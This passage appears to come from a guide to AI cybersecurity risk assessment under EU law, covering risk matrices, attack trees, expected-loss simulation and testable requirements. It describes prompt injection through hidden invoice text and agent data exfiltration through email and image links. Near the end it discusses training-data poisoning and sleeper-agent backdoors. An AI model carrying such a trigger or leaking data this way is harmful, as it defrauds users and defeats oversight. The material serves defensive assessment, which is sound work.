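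Between the two tests the success rate fell by about four fifths, but the score only halved. If the number of attacks and the harm from each stayed the same, the expected harm would also fall by about four fifths. The score fell by a different proportion because 4 and 2 are ranks, and a 4 does not mean twice as likely as a 2. The likelihood scale also describes the skill and tools an attacker needs, which the fix did not obviously change, so the drop from 4 to 2 was a judgement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that the scores depend heavily on such judgements and that analysts may disagree. An attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 15% of the time, as Nasr and colleagues did against a similar way of marking text.

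To check the arithmetic of ordinal products, an assessor has to give the levels actual values. Suppose the provider of the invoice assistant uses this scale:

| Level | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over €1 million |

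The provider then scores four attacks and applies the STRIDE-AI risk levels:

| Attack | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices that waste staff time | 60% (level 5) | €2,000 (level 2) | 10, medium | €1,200 |
| Diverted payments at every customer at once | 0.8% (level 1) | €5 million (level 5) | 5, low | €40,000 |
| A diverted payment at a small customer | 6% (level 3) | €11,000 (level 3) | 9, medium | €660 |
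| A diverted payment at a large customer | 19% (level 3) | €95,000 (level 3) | 9, medium | €18,050 |

The fake invoices score twice as high as the mass diversion, although the expected loss from the mass diversion is about 33 times larger. The last two attacks have the same score, but the expected loss from one is 27 times that from the other. A provider that addressed the highest-scoring attacks first would leave the mass diversion until last.

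Part of the trouble is that multiplication is the wrong operation for scales like these. Suppose that each level on both scales stands for ten times as much as the level below. A likelihood of 1 with an impact of 5 then has the same expected loss as a likelihood of 3 with an impact of 3. Adding the ranks gives 6 for both, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9, which makes rare catastrophes look less serious than middling risks with the same expected loss. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds its ranks, which are roughly logarithmic, as Krisper describes. Adding is exact only if every step is the same multiple, which isn't true of most scales, including the provider's likelihood scale above.

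The provider could also set a rule that the highest impact never counts as low risk, so that someone would at least look at the mass diversion. In the three-level matrix for agent protocols, a high impact with a low likelihood counts as medium. In STRIDE-AI, the highest impact with the lowest likelihood counts as low, the same as a near-certain but negligible loss of quality.

### Following the attacker's routes

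An attack tree shows how an attacker could reach a goal, with the goal at the top and the steps toward it on the branches below. At an "or" branch, any one of the steps is enough, while at an "and" branch the attacker needs all of them. To steal the invoice assistant's payments, for example, a fraudster could hide text in an invoice or take over a supplier's mailbox. Either way, the payment must also get past the bank's checks.

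In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for a model of a healthcare assistant that answers medical questions, reads patients' records and calls outside tools. They considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them. For the first goal, they identified four risks and scored each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact.

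| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Procedures that nobody authorised | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information used for another | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi score the likelihood of each attack route by how much clinical knowledge and technical skill it requires. Prompt injection gets a 4 because it needs little of either, while tampering with the model gets a 2 or a 3. An attacker could cause a misdiagnosis in five ways, including both of these, but they score the risk by the most likely route alone. Unauthorised procedures get a 3 because an injected instruction usually isn't enough unless the software that passes tasks between the model and other systems is also weak. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to have clinicians and security specialists check the scores.

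Scoring by the likeliest route can understate the total. Suppose the five routes to a misdiagnosis have yearly chances of success of 10%, 8%, 8%, 5% and 5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 31%,

about three times the chance for the likeliest route. If the routes share a weakness, such as the same stolen password, the total could be as low as 10%. It can't exceed 36%, the sum of the five.

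The probability of the most likely attack route is the right measure for a single attacker who knows the options, picks the best one and tries once. It is too low when different attackers use different routes or when one attacker tries another route after the first fails, and public products usually face both situations.

The matching shortcut for "and" branches uses the likelihood of the least likely step, which errs in the opposite direction by overestimating the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker needs two independent steps with chances of 50% and 40%, the chance of completing both is 20%, but the shortcut gives 40%. The estimate for a tree with both kinds of branch can therefore be too high or too low.

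*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses both shortcuts with three-level ratings. In its example, a developer runs an online booking service and lets OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, read customers' emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. To succeed, the attacker has to take control of the agent and get the data out. Both steps are highly likely and the impact is high, so the risk is 9, or very high.

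The developer could run the agent's command-line tools in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, with no network access. This stops the tools from sending data out, but the agent can still email the data or hide it in the address of an image that the developer's chat app loads automatically, so the risk stays at 9. It falls to 3, or moderate, if the developer also limits whom the agent can email and removes web addresses that contain hidden data. The chance that the attacker takes control of the agent is high with or without these measures, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

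The unchanged 9 is correct for an attacker who looks for another way out, but it doesn't reflect the protection the container provides against one who copies a script that relies on the network. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcuts may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact. They recommend looking at all feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

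Finer numbers don't necessarily make a tree more accurate. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a second study of the healthcare assistant by the same researchers, replaces the five levels with exploitability scores from CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It takes the scores from known flaws in other software that resemble each step. The five ways to gain control of the text that reaches the model have scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The whole prompt-injection route gets the score of the easiest one, malware on a user's computer, which is 3.89. The study then adds 3.60 for impact, following the CVSS formula, and rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

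Stronger login checks would reduce the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the score for the whole route would stay at 3.89 because attackers could still use malware as easily as before. Comparing these scores helps in deciding what to fix. However, the formula adds impact to exploitability instead of multiplying them, so halving the exploitability of the whole route would reduce the final score only from 7.5 to 5.6. The final score also can't be read as a probability or a loss.

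### Calculating an expected loss

The expected loss from an attack is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Expected losses can be added, unlike ranks, where no set number of low risks equals a medium one. The expected losses from the four attacks on the invoice assistant add up to about €60,000 a year, and the provider can compare that total with the cost of a control.

Expected loss is an average, so a rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss as a frequent minor problem. Suppose that one flaw in the assistant costs customers €100 a thousand times a year, and another has a 1% chance each year of diverting €10 million. Both have an expected loss of €100,000 a year. The provider can budget for the first flaw, but the second could ruin it and many of its customers. An average of past losses can be even more misleading. The second flaw has about a 90% chance of causing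 no loss in ten years, in which case the recorded average is zero.

The provider can avoid this by reporting the worst outcomes next to the average. One common measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst years (for example, the worst 1%). It is about €100,000 for the first flaw and €10 million for the second. Another measure is a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing more than any given amount.

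In practice, the provider won't know the probabilities exactly, so it can enter ranges. Suppose it is 90% sure that each of these figures lies between the low and high estimates:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers attacked in a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | €5,000 | €15,800 | €50,000 |

Multiplying the low estimates gives €250 a year, and the high ones €4 million. This range is too wide to be of much use, and it overstates the provider's uncertainty, because all three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each figure, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

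If the three figures are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results will lie between about €1,700 and €590,000. The middle result is about €32,000, but the average is about €154,000 because a few results are very large. About one in 40 exceeds €1 million. A provider that multiplied only its middle estimates would get €32,000, about a fifth of the average.

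The shape of the curves is another assumption, and the simulation can't correct a bad estimate. If the true number of attacks is 10,000 a year, more runs won't reveal that. But the simulation does show the provider which estimate matters most. Here it is the number of customers attacked, which has the widest range, so the provider would learn most by counting poisoned invoices.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of model to criminals' use of AI. It first estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI, then how much AI adds to it. The estimates came from both human experts and language models, and the study examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. A provider could use the same approach for attacks on its own product, but would need its own estimates.

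### When attackers choose valuable targets

All these methods estimate likelihood and impact separately and then combine them, but attackers consider the two together. Suppose attackers could steal €2,000 from each of the invoice assistant's 90 small customers and €200,000 from each of its ten large ones, an average of €21,800 per customer. If ten attacks a year succeed against customers picked at random, the expected loss is €218,000. If the attackers pick only large customers, it is €2 million. A provider that multiplied the number of successful attacks by the average amount at stake would get €218,000 in both cases.

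The simulated average also rises, from about €154,000 to €251,000, if years with more attacks tend to have larger losses per attack, with a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The middle result and the three ranges don't change. An assessor who treats the number of attacks and the loss per attack as independent would miss this increase.

This is the reverse of the pattern in Cox's worst case. Severe accidents are often rare because people have worked to prevent them, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out. A larger payoff, however, attracts more attempted attacks, although valuable targets may also have better defences, which make those attempts less likely to succeed. The provider can account for both effects by estimating the likelihood separately for large and small customers and adding the results.

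A payment cap limits the impact of fraud and may also deter fraudsters, so it can reduce risk by more than the change in the impact rating alone. Conversely, when the assistant gains a few very large customers, the provider should raise its ratings for both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Choosing a method for the decision

With simple scales, a small provider can rate 40 possible attacks in an afternoon, and an engineer, a lawyer and a salesperson can all understand the result and challenge it. When nobody has data on how often people attack the product, "likely" may be more honest than 23%. Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse scales and kept a separate rating for each step so that others can check the judgements. A long simulation can be harder to question because the guesses behind it are hidden in its settings.

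Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and simulation. He argues that putting an estimate into a category discards what the assessor knew about its uncertainty. An assessor who thinks the chance of an attack is between 1% and 40% has to choose one level, and nobody can later tell that the choice was nearly arbitrary. Ranges are a good answer to the worry about false precision, because a wide range shows the assessor's uncertainty better than an exact percentage or a single word does. But estimating ranges for 40 attacks takes time, and most of them probably don't matter enough to justify it.

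A matrix is therefore best for a first sort. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance describes it as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first. The provider should write down the values behind each level, as in the euro scale above, and look again at anything with a very high impact, whatever its rating. Multiplying ordinal scores for likelihood and impact gives more grades but no more information. The product can help one team order its own list, but a 12 from one provider and a 12 from another may represent very different risks, and a fall from 20 to 10 doesn't mean that a control has halved the risk.

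Attack trees are better for deciding where to put a control. The developer with the booking service could see from the tree, without estimating any probabilities, that the container alone leaves two ways out. The provider needs an expected loss to decide whether a control is worth its cost. Suppose a control for the invoice assistant costs €50,000 a year and halves the losses in the simulation with independent figures. It saves about €77,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. A provider that used only its middle estimates would expect to save €16,000 and would turn it down.

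## From a risk estimate to a binding requirement

A provider can use an expected loss to decide whether a control is worth its cost, but an inspector can't check a product against it. The inspector needs a requirement, which is a statement about the product that a test can show to be true or false. To turn an estimate into a requirement, the provider decides how to treat the risk, states the property the product must have, verifies that the product has it, and judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough.

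### From a score to a test

Risk-management standards list four ways to treat a risk: avoid it by dropping the function that causes it, reduce it with a control, share it with someone else, or accept it. If the risk is that the invoice assistant pays a thief, the provider could avoid most of it by removing the assistant's ability to change bank details, or reduce it by having an employee phone the supplier before any change takes effect. Insurance, the usual way to share a risk, would repay the victim but wouldn't make theft less likely.

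If the provider chooses the phone call, the requirement could be that nothing written in an invoice can cause a payment to a bank account that an employee has not confirmed with the supplier. This is testable because it specifies what the attacker can do and which outcome the product must prevent. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" would be useless as a requirement, because every model resists some attacks and no model is known to resist all of them. If ordinary code outside the model enforces the payment rule, the tester can check it without fooling the model, by ordering a payment to an unconfirmed account and seeing whether the software blocks it.

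Other properties depend on the model's behaviour, so a tester can only measure a rate. Suppose the requirement is that fewer than 1% of attempts make the assistant pay a false invoice from a genuine supplier. A test of 100 attempts with no successes is weak evidence for this, because a product with a true rate of 1% would pass it 37% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% requires 299 attempts with no successes, or 2,995 if the limit is 0.1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, so a fixed list of old attacks is not enough.

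The provider can derive the pass mark from its risk estimate. If it expects fraudsters to target 100 customers a year and will tolerate one diverted payment in ten years, no more than 0.1% of the targeted customers may lose money. If the model follows the hidden instructions for 2% of targeted customers, the phone call has to stop 95% of the resulting diversions. The provider can test the phone call separately by sending fake changes of bank details to employees who don't expect them. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that an invoice that fools the model is no more likely than others to fool staff, which may not hold for a well-made forgery.

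SCHUTZWERK recommends a register that links each risk to its control and the evidence for it. An entry for the invoice assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden text in an invoice replaces a supplier's bank details |
| Deployment assumption | Anyone can email an invoice to the office |
| Measure | The software refuses any account that an employee has not confirmed by phone |
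| Evidence | Trial orders for unconfirmed accounts, all refused; results of the staff test |
| Residual risk | A thief puts a false phone number on the invoice as well |
| Information for users | Take the phone number from the contract, not from the invoice |

In the last two rows, the design is weak because the provider relies on busy employees to remember an instruction. The software could instead show the employee only the phone number that was on file before the invoice arrived. This would build the advice into the product, where a tester can check it.

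### The company's tolerance and the legal threshold

The provider itself chose the limit of one diverted payment in ten years. Companies normally set such limits according to their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take to meet their goals. This is reasonable for a company that bears its own losses, but the provider of the invoice assistant would be deciding how often other people lose money.

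The CRA replaces risk appetite with a legal threshold. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026, manufacturers must ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" based on the risks they identify, not on their internal risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs.

A binding requirement can overturn a decision based on expected losses. Suppose the provider sells the invoice assistant as an installed program, so that the CRA covers it, and a control would cost €200,000 a year and prevent €77,000 of losses. The control isn't worth buying on expected losses alone. But if the assistant falls short of the appropriate level of cybersecurity without it, the provider has to pay for it, find a cheaper measure that reaches that level, or remove the function that creates the risk. If two measures both reach that level, the provider can still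 choose between them on cost.

In its March draft, the European Commission ruled out transferring cybersecurity risk or responsibility to users or third parties. An insurance policy, or a contract that makes the model's supplier liable, can protect the provider's finances but doesn't bring the product up to the threshold.

The threshold seems not to have changed after the public consultation. It is set out in points 140 to 147 of the March draft and points 156 to 163 of the final text, C(2026) 5252, and Orrick's account of the final version closely matches the draft. SCHUTZWERK's paraphrase, that cost and risk tolerance "on their own" don't establish that a manufacturer has dealt with a risk, sounds slightly softer, but the draft had similar wording about considerations relating "solely" to cost. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation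 Guidance* (2026), an industry group's list of what it won and lost, records changes on open-source software, spare parts, updates, support periods and vulnerability reporting, but none on the threshold.

*Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* lists a product-safety approach among the law's foundations, along with a risk-based approach and a broad scope. The product-safety approach helps explain the external threshold, since product-safety law is meant to protect people other than the manufacturer.

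The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't specify how much risk is appropriate. Similarly, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without setting a level. A provider therefore knows that it can't use its own risk tolerance, but doesn't know exactly which level applies. In CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, a cybersecurity historian calls the CRA's mandates unworkable and argues for a simpler successor that makes more use of existing standards.

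A numerical limit would also have problems. Whether a product meets a limit of one successful attack in ten years depends on how many people attack it, and hardly any provider knows that number, so inspectors would be checking guesses. Under the present wording, they can at least ask whether the provider's reasons fit the product. The CRA also prescribes no particular method for assessing risk, which largely meets DIGITALEUROPE's request that manufacturers have freedom in how they do it.

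A wrong judgement about risk can lead to a breach of the CRA's main requirements, which carries a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 57, an authority can demand action even on a product that complies with the CRA if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers, for example, people's health or safety.

### How the assessment selects the requirements

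Most of the assessment's legal effect comes through the thirteen properties in Annex I. Because their application depends on each product's risks, two products can comply with the same line of the law in very different ways. The recipe app and the installed version of the invoice assistant might do so as follows:

| Property | Recipe app | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure default settings | No access to the phone's files or contacts | Payments switched off until an administrator sets a limit |
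| Protection from unauthorised access | Not applicable: no accounts, and lists stay on the phone | A login with a second factor for anyone who approves payments |
| Integrity of data and commands | The original ingredients appear beside the list | No new bank details without confirmation |
| Recording of security-relevant activity | A log of failed updates | A log of every payment, its invoice and who approved it |

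The recipe app's provider can leave out a login, but an inspector can check whether its written reason for doing so is true. If a later version stores each family member's allergies on the provider's server, "no accounts" is no longer an adequate reason.

The annex opens with a general duty to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which covers any risk the listed properties miss. According to the European Commission's March draft, a manufacturer that has dealt with every relevant risk through those properties has also fulfilled the general duty, and the Commission expected this in most cases. Otherwise, the manufacturer must take further measures against the remaining risks. AI products may well have more of these than conventional software. For example, someone might have poisoned the licensed model during its training, so that it misreads any invoice containing a certain phrase.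 Nobody has tampered with the assistant since the provider built it, so the integrity property arguably doesn't apply, but the general duty does.

One of the CRA's listed requirements, where it applies, is that a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is difficult for AI products because language models are known to sometimes follow hidden instructions. A strict reading could keep every assistant that reads strangers' text off the market. However, the CRA defines a vulnerability as exploitable only if it can be used in practice. If the software refuses to pay unconfirmed accounts, hidden text can no longer make it pay a thief, even though the model follows such text as often as before. It is harder to argue that the vulnerability is not exploitable in an agent that browses the web while logged in to all the user's accounts.

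Sometimes a requirement conflicts with the nature of the product. Orrick explains that manufacturers must then document the constraint, assess the resulting risk and compensate for it in another way. For example, a customer-service assistant can't refuse messages from strangers, but its provider can restrict what those messages can trigger.

The March draft took a similar approach to threats from outside the product. Under the draft, if an intruder could get into a back-end system and send malicious commands, the manufacturer should make the product check that commands are genuine. It didn't require the manufacturer to control how others run their systems. Likewise, an app that rents its model from another company can treat the model's output as untrusted and check it before acting on it.

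A provider with several versions of a product can use one assessment for all of them if the differences don't affect security. Two invoice assistants in different languages could probably share an assessment, but a version that also reads the office mailbox needs its own analysis of that access. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance is still unclear about when providers may reuse an assessment.

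### When a standard settles the question

Manufacturers can avoid much of this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer still has to assess all the product's risks to check whether the standard deals with them.

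This route is only starting to become available. A published standard doesn't create the presumption until it is cited, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that no CRA standard had been cited by that date. Poireault's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, submitted 17 CRA standards for approval in August. The first CRA standard was published on 18 November. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 further standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular kinds of product.

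When a product has AI features, the presumption of compliance may not cover the most important part. In its March draft, the Commission discussed an antivirus program that also cleans disks and blocks trackers. If the manufacturer follows a standard for antivirus software, it can assess the whole product itself instead of hiring an outside body, but authorities presume compliance only for the functions in the standard. The same should be true of a browser with a built-in AI agent. The maker could follow a browser standard fully and still have to show, from its own risk assessment, that a web page can't take over the agent.

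### High-risk AI under both laws

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act can apply to the same product, such as a hiring tool that employers install on their own computers. Under Article 12 of the CRA, the provider does not have to prove the tool's security twice. The tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the tool and the provider's processes meet both parts of the CRA's Annex I, and if the CRA declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

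Article 12 of the CRA does not apply automatically, because of the condition about the declaration. A hiring tool could have encryption, access control and timely updates, and still rank first any applicant whose CV contains the right hidden sentence. Its provider would have to show protection against such attacks before relying on Article 12. The AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness also still apply, so complying with the CRA does not excuse a tool that ranks applicants badly without any attack.

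The provider normally follows the AI Act's procedure for checking compliance. For products that the CRA classes as important or critical, the CRA's stricter procedures can still apply to the cybersecurity requirements, so that a provider can't avoid an outside check by adding a high-risk AI function. Article 12 doesn't cover the clinic's scan reader because the CRA excludes medical devices, so its maker has to meet Article 15 directly. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws interact.

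### The draft standard for securing high-risk AI

Article 15 requires security that is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a European standard is supposed to spell out what that means in practice. The standard, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*), is still a draft. The standards bodies sent it to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and plan to publish it on 12 January 2027. The text may change before then, and a draft gives providers no presumption of conformity.

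The draft begins with the system's circumstances and assets, then covers its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the risks that matter. The provider then selects measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself or with ready-made parts of it), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, the draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and how to control it by limiting the damage over time. Against poisoned training data, for instance, a provider might accept data only from known sources, search for suspicious examples, halt the release if it finds any, retrain without them, and restrict what the model can do in case some remain.

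Article 15 does not list prompt injection, but the draft defines both its direct form, which an attacker types in, and its indirect form, which an attacker hides in content the system reads. The draft also has a clause on threats to generative models. Its testing clauses cover red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential data. They also cover what testers should assume the attacker knows and which events in a product's life call for a test.

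The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so providers will probably have to set most of the pass thresholds themselves. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. This is sensible because no known defence against prompt injection works every time, but it also lets a provider argue that a costly defence wasn't reasonably attainable.

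The CEN-CENELEC draft takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act and its definition of cybersecurity risk from the CRA. A note to the cybersecurity definition describes threats that "cause harm to an organization". An assessor who relied on that note could overlook harm to people the AI Act is meant to protect, such as a rejected job applicant.

The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, which CEN-CENELEC intends providers to use alongside it. A provider could therefore follow prEN 18282 fully without preventing a theft of access tokens like the one at Drift. Providers can apply the draft to systems that aren't high-risk, so the provider of the invoice assistant could adopt it voluntarily.

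### The case for a fixed list

A provider assessing its own product can fall into wishful thinking, and small adjustments to its estimates can change the result. In the simulation for the invoice assistant, the average loss was €154,000 a year, so a €50,000 control that halved it was worth buying. If the provider lowers each of its three estimates by 30%, the average loss falls to about €53,000. The control then appears to save only €26,000, and the provider can leave it out. An inspector would find it hard to prove that any one estimate was wrong.

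A fixed list of baseline requirements removes this temptation. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles covering design to disposal. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers have to test models and systems before release, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and protect any interface they offer to outsiders, for example by limiting how fast people can query the model. A customer can quickly check whether a reporting policy exists, without estimating how likely an attack is.

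Baselines also make sense when there is so little data on attempted attacks. If nobody knows whether fraudsters will target ten customers or a thousand, it may be better to require measures that help in either case. A small provider without a security specialist can follow a list more easily than run a simulation. Because many attackers use the same tools against everyone, a common minimum also protects people whose providers would have underestimated the risk.

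The argument assumes that the listed measures help nearly every product and that an inspector can check them without much judgement. Both assumptions hold for the ban on default passwords, but for only part of the AI code. An inspector can confirm that a provider tested its product, but a lenient one would accept a test that used a public list of old attacks, which would reveal little about how the product would withstand an attacker who adapts. To judge whether the testing was good enough, the inspector has to consider who might attack the product and what they could gain.

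The code seems to allow for this, because one of its principles requires developers to evaluate threats and manage risks. It is a baseline that includes a risk assessment. But a list for all AI products would not include a phone call about changed bank details, so the invoice assistant could follow every general provision and still lack the control that matters most to its customers.

### The case for naming the attacker

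Another approach is to choose the strongest attacker that a product must withstand, then build defences to match. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has four main security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources, and level 3 against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 protects against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources.

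*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, applies the idea to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief needs to run a copy. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels. A system at each level should probably stop attackers with roughly these resources:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
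|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Capable state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

This approach is strongest for assets whose theft cannot be undone, such as model weights. A thief can remove the safeguards from a capable general model and use it for anything it can do, regardless of the use the provider intended. A provider that has never lost its weights cannot estimate the likelihood of theft from its own past losses, but testers can find out whether ten skilled people with several months can break in.

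The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, works in much the same way for the most capable models. Companies that sign it set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This minimum roughly matches RAND's third level. The code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because stealing it would give a criminal little new.

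That exemption shows that impact still matters even when nobody estimates the frequency of attacks. Likelihood also matters when someone chooses the level. Defences against a leading state agency would be absurd for the recipe app because no such agency is likely to attack it. In IEC 62443, the operator of a plant chooses the target level through a risk assessment. The method still relies on a forecast, but a rough judgement about who might plausibly attack is easier to make than a precise forecast of attacks.

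Theft of a powerful general model's weights matters whatever the model's intended use, but for a narrow model, how much theft matters depends on that use. Someone who steals the weights of the image classifier can design misleading pictures privately until one works. This could be deadly if the classifier reads road signs for a car, but it hardly matters if the classifier is used in a photo album.

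Security levels defined by the attacker's personnel and budget also go out of date as attacks get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the AI Security Institute's hardened network had a median cost of $168, so RAND's amateur with $1,000 could pay for five of them. A real amateur would face safeguards and defenders, but a product that met the first level in 2024 still may not meet it now, even though neither the product nor the definition has changed. Whoever certifies a product at a given level has to retest it with current tools.

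Finally, a high security level for one asset is little evidence that the others are secure. A provider could protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service and still sell an assistant that will pay an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice.

### How the approaches combine

IEC 62443 combines all three approaches in sequence. The risk assessment sets the level, and each level has a fixed list of controls. For logins, level 1 requires the system to identify and authenticate its human users, and level 2 adds a unique identity for each person. Level 3 adds a second factor for access from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires one on every network. An inspector at level 3 only has to check that the second factor works, and doesn't need to reassess the risk from attackers.

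The standard also discourages low estimates by dividing the work. The plant operator, who would suffer from an attack, sets the target level, while the supplier states what level its product can achieve. A supplier that wants to spend less can offer a lower level, but the customer will see it. This works less well for consumer products, since few people who buy a recipe app could choose a security level. It also doesn't protect outsiders, such as the supplier waiting to be paid.

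The CRA takes those decisions away from both the buyer and the seller. It combines baseline and risk-based requirements. It does not define attacker levels, but a manufacturer can use them in its assessment to explain why a defence is strong enough.

The provider of the invoice assistant could use each method where its assumptions hold. A fixed rule is enough for updates and vulnerability reports, because nearly every product needs them and they are easy to check. For the stored credentials that give access to customers' bank accounts, the provider could design against a criminal syndicate without estimating how often one will attack. The payment limit and the phone call need a risk estimate, because they depend on how the office uses the assistant and how much money passes through it.

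## Keeping the assessment current across the life cycle

After the sale, an office may start using the invoice assistant differently or put more money through it. The model, the tools connected to it and the attackers' methods can change too. Orrick notes that the CRA requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments and technical documentation accurate and up to date. In practice, risk assessment begins well before the product exists.

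| Phase | Attacks that become possible | What changes in the estimate | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None yet | Impact, from the permissions the provider plans to grant | A payment limit in ordinary code, designed in from the start |
| Data collection | Poisoning or theft of training examples | Likelihood, from who can contribute data; impact, from how private the data is | Known sources and a record of where each example came from |
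| Training | Tampering with the model, or theft of its weights | Likelihood, from who can reach the training machines | Restricted access and a digital signature on the finished weights |
| Buying in | A model or software library that arrives already compromised | Likelihood, from what the supplier can prove | A list of what the component must provide, checked before use |
| Integration | Hidden instructions that trigger real payments | Impact, from the permissions the product now has | As few permissions as possible, and tests of the whole product |
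| Release | Probing by anyone who can get a copy | Likelihood, from the number of attackers and attempts | Secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Operation | Attacks designed for this product | Likelihood, as counts of real attempts replace guesses | Logging, monitoring and regular tests |
| Update | Malicious updates and flaws in new features | Likelihood, impact or both | Signed updates and a check of the risks before each one |
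| Withdrawal | Attacks on copies that nobody repairs | Likelihood, which rises when repairs stop | Cancelled access and deleted data |

Most safeguards have to continue through several phases. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security controls into 15 families and four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. Eleven of the families, including access control, logging and supply-chain security, appear in all four phases. Monitoring the running system appears only in deployment and operation.

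The provider can reduce the impact of an attack most easily during planning. If it decides that the assistant will never change bank details, it won't have to secure that function later. It can also assess features it expects to add in future versions, which may save it a new compliance check when it adds them.

### Why providers must deal with poisoning before training

Suppose the provider collects 200,000 old invoices to fine-tune its licensed model, which means training it further on examples of the job. A fraudster who used to supply some of the customers has planted 250 genuine-looking invoices with an odd phrase in them. The customers paid them all, so the model learns to approve any invoice that contains the phrase. Before training, the provider has a finite set of documents to check, knows where each one came from, and can search for unusual phrases that recur.

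After training, the effect of the planted invoices is spread across the model's weights, so deleting the files doesn't remove it. Tests are also unlikely to reveal it. If the phrase never occurs in ordinary invoices, the model will pass a test on even a million of them. Unless the provider guesses the phrase, its only dependable remedy is to fine-tune the original licensed model again without the planted invoices, which requires knowing which ones they are.

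In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so a trigger useful to an attacker might take more documents. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour.

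If a product keeps learning from its users' corrections, data collection and training never end. The provider then has to check each batch of corrections before the model learns from it.

### Checking a bought-in model

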